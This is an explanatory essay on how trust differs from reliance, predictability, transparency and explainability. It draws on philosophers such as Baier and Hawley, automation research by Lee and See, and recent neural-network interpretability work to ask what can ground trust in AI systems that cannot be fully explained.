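# Trust, Transparency, Explainability and Predictability: How They Differ, and What Grounds Trust in Systems That Cannot Be Fully Explained

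## What trust is and how it differs from reliance

Trust is an attitude in which one party depends on another for something and accepts that this could go badly. Transparency, explainability and predictability are properties of a person, institution or machine, and concern what an observer can respectively find out, understand or foresee about it. Discussions of technology often treat the four together, on the assumption that people will trust a system once they can inspect it or learn its reasons. Philosophers have mainly studied trust between people, and much of their debate is about what trust involves beyond mere reliance. Machine-learning systems, whose workings even their makers do not fully understand, have made this question more important in practice.

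Suppose a woman has to be up at six. She might set an alarm clock, or a friend might promise to call her. Either way, she plans her morning on the assumption that something will wake her, and she may still oversleep. If the clock fails, she is annoyed and perhaps buys a better one, but if her friend couldn't be bothered to call, she has a complaint against him and expects an apology.

On both evenings she relies on something. To rely on an event, a person need only "plan on it happening", according to the philosopher Richard Holton's 1994 account, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. She need not believe that it will happen. The clock may be old and she may doubt it, but she still relies on it because there is no other in the house. Since relying doesn't require being sure, a person can rely on something and still see herself as at risk. Trust involves accepting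 a risk, so it could hardly be a form of reliance if relying required certainty.

The complaint against the friend is the difference between the evenings. Annette Baier used it as a test in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the paper that set the terms of the modern debate. She wrote that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". We can also rely on people without trusting them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have had no grievance, because they had only relied on him. Reliance can also continue after trust is lost. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there and count on the new security guards to deter poisoners.

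Baier first defined trust, approximately, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will. The vulnerability comes largely from discretion. Someone who looks after a thing for another person has to judge how to do it, and so can harm it or overstep, like Baier's babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple. Someone who checks the other person's every step leaves them no such discretion and, past some point, no longer trusts them.

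Betrayal is a good but not infallible sign of trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, hoping that this will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If he does misuse the car, the parents are disappointed, but "betrayed" seems too strong a word because they half expected it.

### Who trusts whom, and to do what

A man may trust his neighbour to water the plants but not to look after his daughter. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. Paul Faulkner disagrees, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. He points to infants, who trust their mothers with no task in mind, and concludes that plain "A trusts B" is the more basic notion. He may be right about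 how trust begins in a human life, but the three-place form is still more useful for judging a surgeon or a piece of software, since skill at one task may be little evidence of skill at another.

When A trusts B to do X, A relies on B to be both competent and willing to do it. B may be willing but not competent. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures, describes an exercise in which a psychotherapist has one patient fall backwards into the arms of another, who says "Trust me!" but is too weak to hold the weight. The friend who could not be bothered to ring was able to call but unwilling.

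Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party that consists of at least competence and willingness. Trust is an attitude that someone else may or may not take toward that party. People can therefore trust a confidence trickster who doesn't deserve it, or fail to trust an honest stranger.

### What trust adds to reliance

The simplest answer is that trust adds nothing to reliance. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust people is to judge the risk of relying on them to be low. The model is Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, quoted in *The practice of trust*, on which trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that he will do something helpful, or at least harmless, to consider cooperating with him. His reasons for doing it make no difference. Jones objects that this erases the line between trust and mere reliance. The alarm clock supports her objection, since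 its owner can put the chance of its ringing at 99% and still have nobody to reproach when it stays silent. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) add in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that a truster needs a theory of the other's mind, a structure of beliefs and goals that cannot be seen in a single number. These objections concern the definition of trust. A probability may still be all that anyone needs to decide whether to rely on something, as it plainly is with an alarm clock.

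Russell Hardin brought motive back into the definition of trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he described trust as "encapsulated interest" (the passage is reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). I trust you because I think you value our relationship continuing and so have your own interest in taking my interests into account. On this view, the friend rings at six because he wants to remain a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He serves their interests well enough to keep them, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Hardin's account therefore seems to capture reliability but miss what the women care about.

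For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it means relying on another person's goodwill towards oneself, rather than on his habits, fear or desire for profit, and betrayal is the discovery that the goodwill was lacking. The chief objection is that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism and expect no goodwill at all, and Holton noted that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones once defended a goodwill theory but later gave it up. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the theory leaves out the conscientious doctor, and if the term is broadened to include her, it means little more than "some positive motive or other".

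Other theories explain trust by what the truster expects *of* the other person. Margaret Urban Walker distinguishes predicting that people will act in a certain way from holding that they should. Kant's neighbours only predicted what he would do, whereas the woman waiting for her friend's call also thinks her friend should call. Jones now favours a trust-responsiveness theory of this expectation, as do Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit. On this theory, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her to do something as a reason to do it, and to trust her is to expect this of her. She must therefore know that someone is counting on her, which is a problem for the theory because much trust goes unnoticed. Baier's traveller, for example, falls asleep on a train and trusts the strangers around him not to take advantage, though they may never have thought about him.

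Katherine Hawley argued that expectations of this kind are in place only when there is a commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it, whatever her motive. A colleague who always brings too much lunch and gives away the leftovers has made no commitment, so someone who goes hungry on the day she eats it all cannot feel betrayed. He could if they had agreed to eat together. Commitments may be implicit, trivial or even unwelcome, so the account is flexible but rather vague about what a truster can expect. Andrew Kirton has raised a sharper objection, using a case in which someone seems to trust others to break a commitment. A sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusts the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers are fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers do their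 duty, and the sailor, who nearly drowns, feels betrayed.

Critics have also challenged the reliance half of Hawley's definition. Jonathan Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, imagines Ethel, who is going on holiday. Alice promises to water her plants, but Ethel gives the job to Alistair, who has been having a hard time and needs a reason to leave the house. Ethel does not rely on Alice, yet she surely still trusts her. Hawley's wording implies that Ethel distrusts Alice, because Ethel believes Alice has made a commitment but does not rely on her to keep it. Tallant proposes a small change, so that trusting Alice requires only believing that one could rely on her if necessary. Joshua Kelsall goes further and rejects the idea that trust is a kind of reliance, partly because he thinks this idea cannot explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal. *Trust,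 Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a related puzzle, which is that practical considerations, such as having only one clock in the house, can be reasons to rely on something but not reasons to trust it. Tallant's case shows that one can trust someone without relying on them at that moment, but it does less to undermine the common view that, in ordinary cases, a person who trusts has also staked something on the outcome.

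The theories discussed so far that add something to reliance find it in the other party's mind or commitments. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, finds it in the truster instead. To trust something, in his sense, is to rely on it with a general disposition not to question it. A climber trusts a rope in this way, but a walker who tests each step across a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it. One objection is that ropes and fields cannot betray anyone, and Sanford Goldberg suggests that when a designed object fails, the sense of betrayal is directed at its makers. Nguyen replies that nobody made the ground, and that a climber who wonders about an old rope is asking about that rope and its history of use, regardless of what the manufacturer intended. He argues that people feel betrayed by objects much as they feel betrayed by a failing memory,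 because they had made the object part of their own functioning.

The reply explains the feeling of betrayal better than it shows that the feeling is fair, and Nguyen does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism. He presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside others that only agents can receive. Whether anyone can trust a machine depends heavily on which form is meant. The woman who no longer thinks about her alarm clock trusts it in Nguyen's sense, but not in any other sense that goes beyond reliance. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) proposes that the most basic trust is a primitive stance towards people, objects and one's own senses, that it comes before justified belief, and that it cannot be defined as reliance plus something else.

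Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of trust, and some have concluded that the word names several attitudes. The disagreement affects what counts as evidence that trust is well placed. On Hardin's view, the relevant evidence concerns the trusted party's interests. On Baier's, it concerns their motives, and on Hawley's, what they have committed to do and whether they are likely to do it. Competence matters on nearly all of the theories.

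### Performance trust and moral trust

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) reports that the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how people use and understand words related to trust and found that the words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Reliable and capable make up performance trust, while sincere and ethical make up moral trust. People tend to judge machines on performance, and usually judge one another on both.

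The finding about how words cluster shows that "Can I trust this?" often combines several questions whose answers may conflict, though it doesn't settle what trust is. Wood gives the example of a weapons targeting system that finds enemy vehicles capably and reliably but ignores nearby civilians. Another system, designed with restraint, strikes less often, so it is less reliable as a weapon but may be more ethical. A regular army and a peacekeeping force could reasonably disagree about whether to trust the same lethal drone because they want it to do different things, so the X in the three-place relation differs for each force.

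### Justified trust and well-grounded trust

If the friend has kept every such promise for ten years, the woman's trust in him is reasonable, even if this time he stays out drinking and forgets. It would be unreasonable for her to trust a man she met an hour ago who has already broken two promises that evening, even if he rings at six sharp.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. Whether trust succeeds is a separate question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which trust succeeds if and only if the trusted party takes care of the matter as the truster entrusted it. Calling on time once does not make the new acquaintance trustworthy, since he may have called only because he had not yet gone to bed. A good outcome is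 therefore weak evidence that the trust was well-grounded, and trust that ends badly was not necessarily foolish.

Someone deciding whether to trust can judge only whether the trust is justified, because the outcome is not yet known. For such decisions, warranted trust therefore means trust backed by good reasons, however things turn out. These reasons need not all be evidence of trustworthiness. The parents who lend the car have little such evidence, and their trust is justified, if at all, by the good they hope it will do.

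### Predictability, transparency and explainability

Official definitions sometimes blur the line between trust, which is an attitude, and the properties that may support it. Wood notes that in 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted a definition in which the beliefs that make up trust include beliefs about predictability, benevolence, competence and integrity. A belief about a system's predictability is an attitude, but predictability itself, like transparency and explainability, is a property the system has relative to an observer. Even an alarm clock is more predictable, transparent and explainable to some people than to others.

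Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do. An alarm clock is more predictable to the woman who set it than to a guest in the next room. Transparency is how much information is available to a given person about how a system is built, how it works or what it is doing. A watchmaker who has opened the back of the clock has plenty of this information, while its owner, looking at the dial, has little. Explainability is whether a person can be given a true and understandable account of why a system produced a given output. For example, an owner who forgot to put the clock back an hour in October can be told that this is why it rang at five.

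## Trust and predictability

We can predict people very well without trusting them. Kant's neighbours did so when they used his habits as a clock. Baier gives other examples: a comedian counts on how an audience will react, an advertiser on how customers will, and a blackmailer or kidnapper on fear. A blackmailer who has chosen his victim carefully may predict what she will do better than her friends can, but he does not trust her.

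Suppose a man steals something every time he visits a certain shop. The shopkeeper can predict his behaviour better than any honest customer's, so she keeps the whisky behind the counter. She might say, ironically, that she trusts him to steal. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships* (2025), the psychologist John Rempel thinks the core of trust is how certain a person is that the future will unfold as she expects, and on that view it makes sense to "trust" an enemy to do harm. But most people would never call the enemy trustworthy, so Rempel calls the confident expectation of harm distrust. He separates distrust from low trust, in which a person does not know what to expect. The shopkeeper has low trust in a first-time customer. If she then watches him steal on ten visits in a row, he becomes more predictable to her, and her low trust turns into distrust.

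People also trust those whose actions they cannot predict. A surgeon begins a routine operation, finds scar tissue that the scan did not show, and changes her plan. Neither she nor her patient could have predicted which cuts she would make. He trusts her partly because she can depart from the plan. A surgeon who made the same cuts whatever she found would be more predictable, but few patients who knew this would choose her.

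Such cases are common because, as Baier argued, people who look after something for others usually need discretion, and discretion leaves open what they will do. A reader of her paper objected that a child whose mother trusts him to post a letter has no discretion. Baier replied that life is full of surprises, and that in Washington on Inauguration Day the mailboxes were sealed for security. A child who finds the mailbox sealed has to decide for himself what to do with the letter.

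Her example of the library stacks is harder to analyze. A woman walks into a lonely part of the library after judging the few people there to be harmless. She seems to trust them to do more than leave her alone, because if a shelf of books began to topple and one of these strangers shoved her out of the way, she would be grateful, even though the shove was sudden and perhaps painful. But her trust doesn't cover every well-meant act, since she would hardly welcome a stranger who grabbed her from behind to teach her to be more careful. Nobody could list in advance every act her trust allows. She counts on something closer to a result, that she will leave the stacks unharmed, with some limits on how others may bring it about.

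### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

A patient cannot foresee the surgeon's cuts, but he predicts that he will probably wake up better off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, examines this kind of prediction in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident before he gets into the car that they will reach the airport.

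Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because people ordinarily predict the end of a process by working through its steps, as astronomers do when they calculate where the planets will be. The passenger can predict the end without working through the steps or even knowing where in the city the journey starts. But he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to drive it. These are beliefs about willingness and competence, the two parts of trustworthiness, so the passenger's prediction rests on much the same beliefs as his trust.

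Chess is a purer case. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict Garry Kasparov's next move, and in any given position he would guess the same move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player only raises the probability he gives to a Kasparov win.

The idea of Vingean uncertainty goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, explains why with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it does by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but the stronger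 he believes the program to be, the surer he is that it will win.

The entry then adds a second program, RandomBlue. For each position, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. On any given turn, the observer has the same expectations about which move each program will make. He still expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

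The observer also reacts differently to a surprising move depending on which program plays it. Deep Blue chooses one move over another only if its search gives the chosen move a higher expected value. So if it plays a move he thought unlikely, he concludes that it has probably found a better move than the one he expected, and his hopes fall. If RandomBlue plays the same move, he concludes that the random draw produced a poor one, and his hopes rise. Similarly, a medical student who sees a trusted surgeon make an unexpected cut has reason to think the surgeon noticed something she missed, while the same cut by a fellow student would alarm her.

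An observer can be unsure what someone will do and still expect an acceptable outcome. Information theory measures uncertainty about an action in bits, with the formula H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the observer gives to action i. If an observer thinks a surgeon is equally likely to make any of five moves, the observer's uncertainty is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Suppose only one of the five moves is right for a given patient, each is right equally often, and the surgeon picks the right one 99% of the time. The observer should then give a 99% chance to an acceptable outcome. If someone else chose among the five moves by drawing lots, the observer would be equally uncertain about the action but should give an acceptable outcome only a 20% chance. A thief who always steals leaves 0 bits of uncertainty and a 0% chance of an acceptable outcome.

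Measuring uncertainty about the outcome instead would not help. The surgeon's 99% chance of success leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and the thief's certain theft leaves none, so the thief is still slightly more predictable than the surgeon. Neither kind of predictability distinguishes a certain harm from a certain benefit. For example, Deep Blue's opponent may be certain that he will lose.

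A confident prediction of a good outcome doesn't always amount to trust either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a thermostat fits his description. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter concluded that knowing the result without knowing the actions isn't mysterious, since every control system works this way. He seems to be right, and the example also shows that a system can be predictable in this way without having goodwill, a commitment or even a mind. The householder relies on the thermostat but may have no further attitude towards it.

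Yudkowsky's argument works best where the goal is known. The rules of chess define winning, and the passenger knows where his friend is trying to go. Arbital allows that an observer may understand a capable agent's methods better than its goals. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, but still have no idea what the electricity was for. The machine's evident quality would be a reason to expect it to achieve its purpose, but not to expect that humans would like the result. An AI system whose makers have to infer its goals from its behaviour lies somewhere between the friend and the alien machine, depending on how well they have inferred those goals.

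### Predictable failures

When people can predict where a system will go wrong, they can catch more of its errors with the same amount of checking. Suppose two systems read X-rays and each makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. All the first system's errors fall within 100 cases that its users can flag in advance, perhaps because the images are blurred. If a radiologist checks those 100 cases and recognises the mistakes, she removes every error. The second system's errors are scattered unpredictably across all 1,000 cases, so she would have to check every case to remove them all. If she had time for only 100, she could expect to catch about 5 errors and miss 45.

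Both systems are 95% accurate, so a hospital could not choose between them on accuracy alone. The first system is wrong on half the flagged cases and on none of the others, so the radiologist can accept 900 of its readings unchecked. But if the flags missed 5 of the 50 errors, about one in 180 unflagged readings would be wrong, and nobody would check them.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See call trust specific when it follows what a particular function of a machine can do, or what the machine can do at a particular moment, rather than a general impression of the whole. The first system makes this kind of trust possible. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* would have needed it. When their automated navigation system malfunctioned, they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran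 aground.

Wood bases his account of trust in opaque AI on the ability to foresee failures. He argues that soldiers and doctors who work with such systems should think of themselves less as users than as handlers, like those of military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind or predict everything it will do, but has a feel for when conditions are likely to make it misbehave, and so when to keep it on the leash. In Wood's view this feel comes more from familiarity than from technical knowledge. He observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

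Much of the familiarity comes from training. A Labrador trained to retrieve game and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch on command, but the retriever will bolt over any obstacle, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Someone who saw the dogs being trained knows this. Wood therefore wants the future handlers of an AI system to be present while its developers train it, to learn what data they use, and to try to trick or break it. They should also help with repairs after a mission, so they learn why something went wrong. A military unit that only buys a finished system lacks this familiarity, like someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey.

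Wood admits that the comparison with dogs fails in several ways. A dog makes its mistakes alone, but a single AI system may run many weapons at once and repeat the same mistake in all of them. Dogs err out of fear or frenzy, whereas a machine may err because of a programming fault, enemy jamming or poisoned training data, so a handler has to learn to look for different signs. A machine's mistake may also indicate a larger defect, while a dog's is usually specific to the situation. Wood thinks a dog can be sincere but doubts that an AI system could be.

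Wood also worries that handlers might become too fond of robots that are meant to be lost in place of people. One bomb-disposal soldier brought a wrecked robot to the repair shop in tears and asked the staff to repair "Scooby-Doo", and another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. Wood suggests pairing a handler with a program that can move between vehicles, so the vehicle remains expendable, but he expects the problem to return with each generation of soldiers.

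Wood concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not bring predictability, which is a more serious problem for the analogy. He says that owners are not always as good at predicting their pets' behaviour as people with more technical knowledge, although they can often tell when something is "off". If he is right, familiarity can make people more trusting without making them much better at foreseeing mistakes. This problem may be worse with software than with pets, because a company can replace the model behind a product overnight.

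Wood offers little evidence that people can develop this feel for an AI system. He cites pilots who trust their aircraft and tank commanders who sense that something is wrong with their vehicles, but the faults of these machines have physical causes and often physical signs. He is also unsure whether explanations from an AI system would improve a handler's foresight or give him a false sense of security, and in 2026 he still leaves this to future experiments on human-machine teams. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman on a related question, whether people who are inclined to trust automation miss more of its failures. In the condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as complacent about automation on a questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7%. So a trusting temperament does not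 necessarily make people miss errors. But the participants were noticing failures as they occurred, which is easier than predicting which cases will go wrong.

### Predictability in psychological models

Psychologists have tended to give predictability a larger role in trust than philosophers have, usually as its starting point. *Trust in close relationships* (1985), by John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, surveyed established couples and divided trust into predictability, dependability and faith. The scoring notes for their questionnaire (York University copy) define these. Predictability concerns how consistent a partner's specific behaviour has been. Dependability concerns the qualities that justify confidence in the partner when there is a risk of getting hurt. Faith is confidence that the partner will be caring and responsive in an uncertain future. The researchers expected trust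 to develop in that order, since a new couple have little to go on except each other's behaviour.

The predictability questions measure more than foresight. In the version on PsyToolkit, a website for psychological tests, one asks whether the partner behaves in a very consistent manner. Another asks whether the respondent feels uncomfortable when the partner has to make decisions that affect her. A woman might know exactly what her husband will decide and dread it, and her discomfort would lower her predictability score. One of the faith questions asks whether she feels secure with him in unfamiliar situations, where past behaviour is little guide. In this model, trust between partners starts with predictability, but mature trust is largely the trust that remains when prediction is difficult.

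In his 2025 retrospective, Rempel calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered" and says its results should count as preliminary, including the finding that faith was more closely associated with love and happiness than the other two parts of trust were. His later research supports the view that partners care about more than consistency. In a study of 82 couples, he and Holmes asked some participants to recall a time when their partner had let them down, then had every couple discuss a difficult issue in their relationship. Couples with high trust reacted most positively to the discussion when they had just recalled a disappointment. In a two-year study with Paul Miller, changes in trust depended less on how partners behaved in a conflict than on the motives each saw in the other's behaviour. The same act could therefore raise trust in one couple and lower it in another, even if it was equally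 predictable in both.

Bonnie Muir applied the three-part model to machines. She and Neville Moray then tested it in 1996 with people who supervised a simulated pasteurising plant and rated their trust in its automatic controls. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the participants thought the controls were. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance.

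According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, Muir and Moray predicted that trust would grow from predictability to dependability and then to faith, but their results suggested the opposite order. A plausible explanation is that a new operator has to start using the plant before she has seen how it behaves, so she can begin only with faith in the machine or in the people who built it. But the result may not be sound, and it would be unwise to rely much on either order. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) report that their group's earlier work failed to replicate the result, and they set out to repeat the original experiment in full.

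Lee and See's own model sorts the information that can support trust into three kinds, which avoids the question of order. Performance information describes what the automation does. They include predictability here, along with reliability and ability. Process information describes how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose information describes why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use. A driver might know that a car's cruise control has always held its speed (performance), that it works by adjusting the throttle (process), and that its makers meant it for open roads (purpose).

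Lee and See are not quite consistent about predictability. They list it under performance, but when they sort the findings of earlier studies into their three groups, they put the "predictability" in a 1967 study by Jennings under process. The word can fit either group. A driver can predict that the car will hold 100 km/h because it always has, or because she understands the throttle, but only understanding the throttle is likely to help her anticipate a problem on an icy hill.

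They also argue that trust is more fragile when it has only one basis, and that understanding motives makes it sturdier than a record of reliable performance does. If the patient knew only that his surgeon always made the same three cuts, a fourth would look like a mistake. Because he also knows what she is trying to do, he can see it as a response to something she found.

### The European definition

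The European Commission's expert group on AI took its 2019 definition of trust from a 2018 article by Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang, published by Cutter, a business publisher. The definition describes trust as a set of beliefs about benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, a willingness to depend on another party in a risky situation, or a combination of the two. Wood complains that the group adopted this wording without analysis, and that the EU's AI Act refers to the group's guidelines without explaining what it means to trust an AI system.

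Listing predictability alongside benevolence is useful because, if all four beliefs must be favourable, the shopkeeper does not trust the thief. But the definition does not specify what about the trusted party must be predictable. If it means their actions, it excludes the patient who trusts a surgeon to improvise. If it means outcomes, predictability adds little to the other beliefs, since the passenger already expected to reach the airport because his friend was well-meaning and able. Predictability might still add the belief that the friend is consistent, since someone who is kind and capable on most days may be drunk on others.

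Willingness to depend is too broad to count as trust by itself. Baier's customers at the shop with the poisoned food were still willing to depend after they had lost their trust. Lee and See offer a clearer model, based on the work of the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They class trust as an attitude, so an operator can trust an automatic controller and still not use it, for instance because she has no time to switch it on. The European definition includes the beliefs that precede this attitude and the intention that follows it, but not the attitude itself.

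The ambiguity could matter when a company has to show that people have reason to trust its product. For example, a program might reject every loan application from one district of a city. Its decisions there would be perfectly consistent, and anyone living in the district could predict them.

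## Trust and transparency

The people in that district can predict the program's answer, but they cannot tell whether it uses postcodes, incomes or old repayment records, or whether anyone at the bank has noticed the pattern. The bank's engineers may know all this and still be unable to say why the program learned to treat the district as it does. The program's transparency therefore depends on who wants to understand it and which facts they want to know.

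Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced the opacity of algorithms to secrecy, lack of technical skill, and scale. Secrecy is the obstacle with COMPAS, a program that several US states use to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Its developer treats the calculations as trade secrets and does not release them for audit, as Joel Walmsley explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (2020). If the bank published the code of its loan program, most applicants would lack the skill to read it. Scale is the difficulty for the engineers, because a machine-learning system derives its own rules from data, and those rules may combine thousands of numbers in a way that matches no reason a person would give. Burrell describes a "mismatch" between this mathematics and human-scale reasoning.

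A court could end the secrecy by ordering disclosure, and a programmer could read the code on the applicants' behalf. Neither step would help the engineers, who already have the files and know how to read them.

### Algorithm, code and run

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), examines what even experts may not know about a system they built or use, leaving aside ignorance caused by secrecy or lack of skill. She distinguishes functional, structural and run transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it. Scientists assemble them from separate models of oceans, clouds, sea ice and so on, and make the parts work together with kludges, local fixes that have no basis in theory. After enough of these fixes, the model may no longer follow the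 algorithm its builders would describe.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model on two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though cosmologists understood the calculation well enough.

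Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons to measure the cosmic microwave background, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Even someone who understood every line of the code would not find that error by rereading the code.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a small neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. An engineer can trace every neuron's response to a new photograph and work out how the network will classify it, but she may still not know why those responses add up to "cat", or how much each neuron contributed. The kind of transparency a person needs therefore depends on what they are worried about. A prisoner who suspects that his risk score reflects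 biased arrest records needs to know where the data came from, which a copy of the algorithm would not show.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Hajo Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat opacity as a property of AI systems and others as a feature of the human observer's situation. In 2009, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to an observer. On his definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing whether and why the result is right. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know all of these elements.

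A computer-aided proof with thousands of cases may be essentially opaque to a human. Creel points out that someone could print out the cases and check them line by line, but this might take longer than a lifetime. No line has to be secret or difficult for this to be true. A team could divide up the work, but then each member would have to trust the others' checking.

The word "all" makes Humphreys' standard strict, and a system that fails it may still be transparent enough for a given purpose. It is also hard to tell whether a system is essentially opaque or people have so far studied it the wrong way, since we would expect years of failure to understand it in either case.

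In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata claimed that researchers had been looking at neural networks in the wrong way. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and calls his essay an informal working hypothesis. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including Cammarata, had taken this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. He had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he asked what they had in common, and he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. He writes that saying a neuron has a jumble of meanings is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *I Can See Everything*.

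His figures for GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons, show how opacity can change over time. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he interpreted only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model itself did not change in those three years. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, he puts the share of units with one main job at about 90%. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

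The main weakness of the GPT-2 XL figure is not sampling error, which is only about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons, but its dependence on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He treats this as one neuron with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two or three meanings. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

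Other critics doubt that readable neurons would make a network understandable. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be roughly right, because they seem to measure different things. Someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how the neurons together produce the network's behavior. Nanda similarly worries that people could work out part of a neuron's role without being sure they had found all of it.

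Later work gives the hypothesis some practical support. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is far from a full understanding of a network, but it suggests that the neurons' meanings are less arbitrary than many researchers once thought. If Cammarata is even partly right, a long record of failing to understand a system is poor evidence that it is inherently opaque.

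### Monitoring and trust

Greater transparency gives people more opportunity to check, and some philosophers think that checking drives out trust. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to her.
2. Monitoring her removes some of that vulnerability.
3. So, beyond some point, the more one monitors her, the less one trusts her.

The premise about vulnerability is familiar from Baier, who also called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. In 1988 the economist Partha Dasgupta made the related point that trust comes before one can monitor what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people also trust when they could monitor someone but choose not to, out of respect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a woman who trusts a man to drive the car straight home after work,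 then secretly follows him all the way. By the end it is hard to say she still trusts him.

Much the same is true of a father who hides a camera on a bookshelf and watches the babysitter on his phone from a restaurant forty minutes away. He does not seem to trust her. But he could do very little from there to prevent an accident, and the camera can't make her more careful if she doesn't know about it, so he is almost as vulnerable as he would be without it. By contrast, a mother whose landlord has put a camera in the hall may be less vulnerable because the sitter behaves better in front of it, yet she trusts the sitter no less than before.

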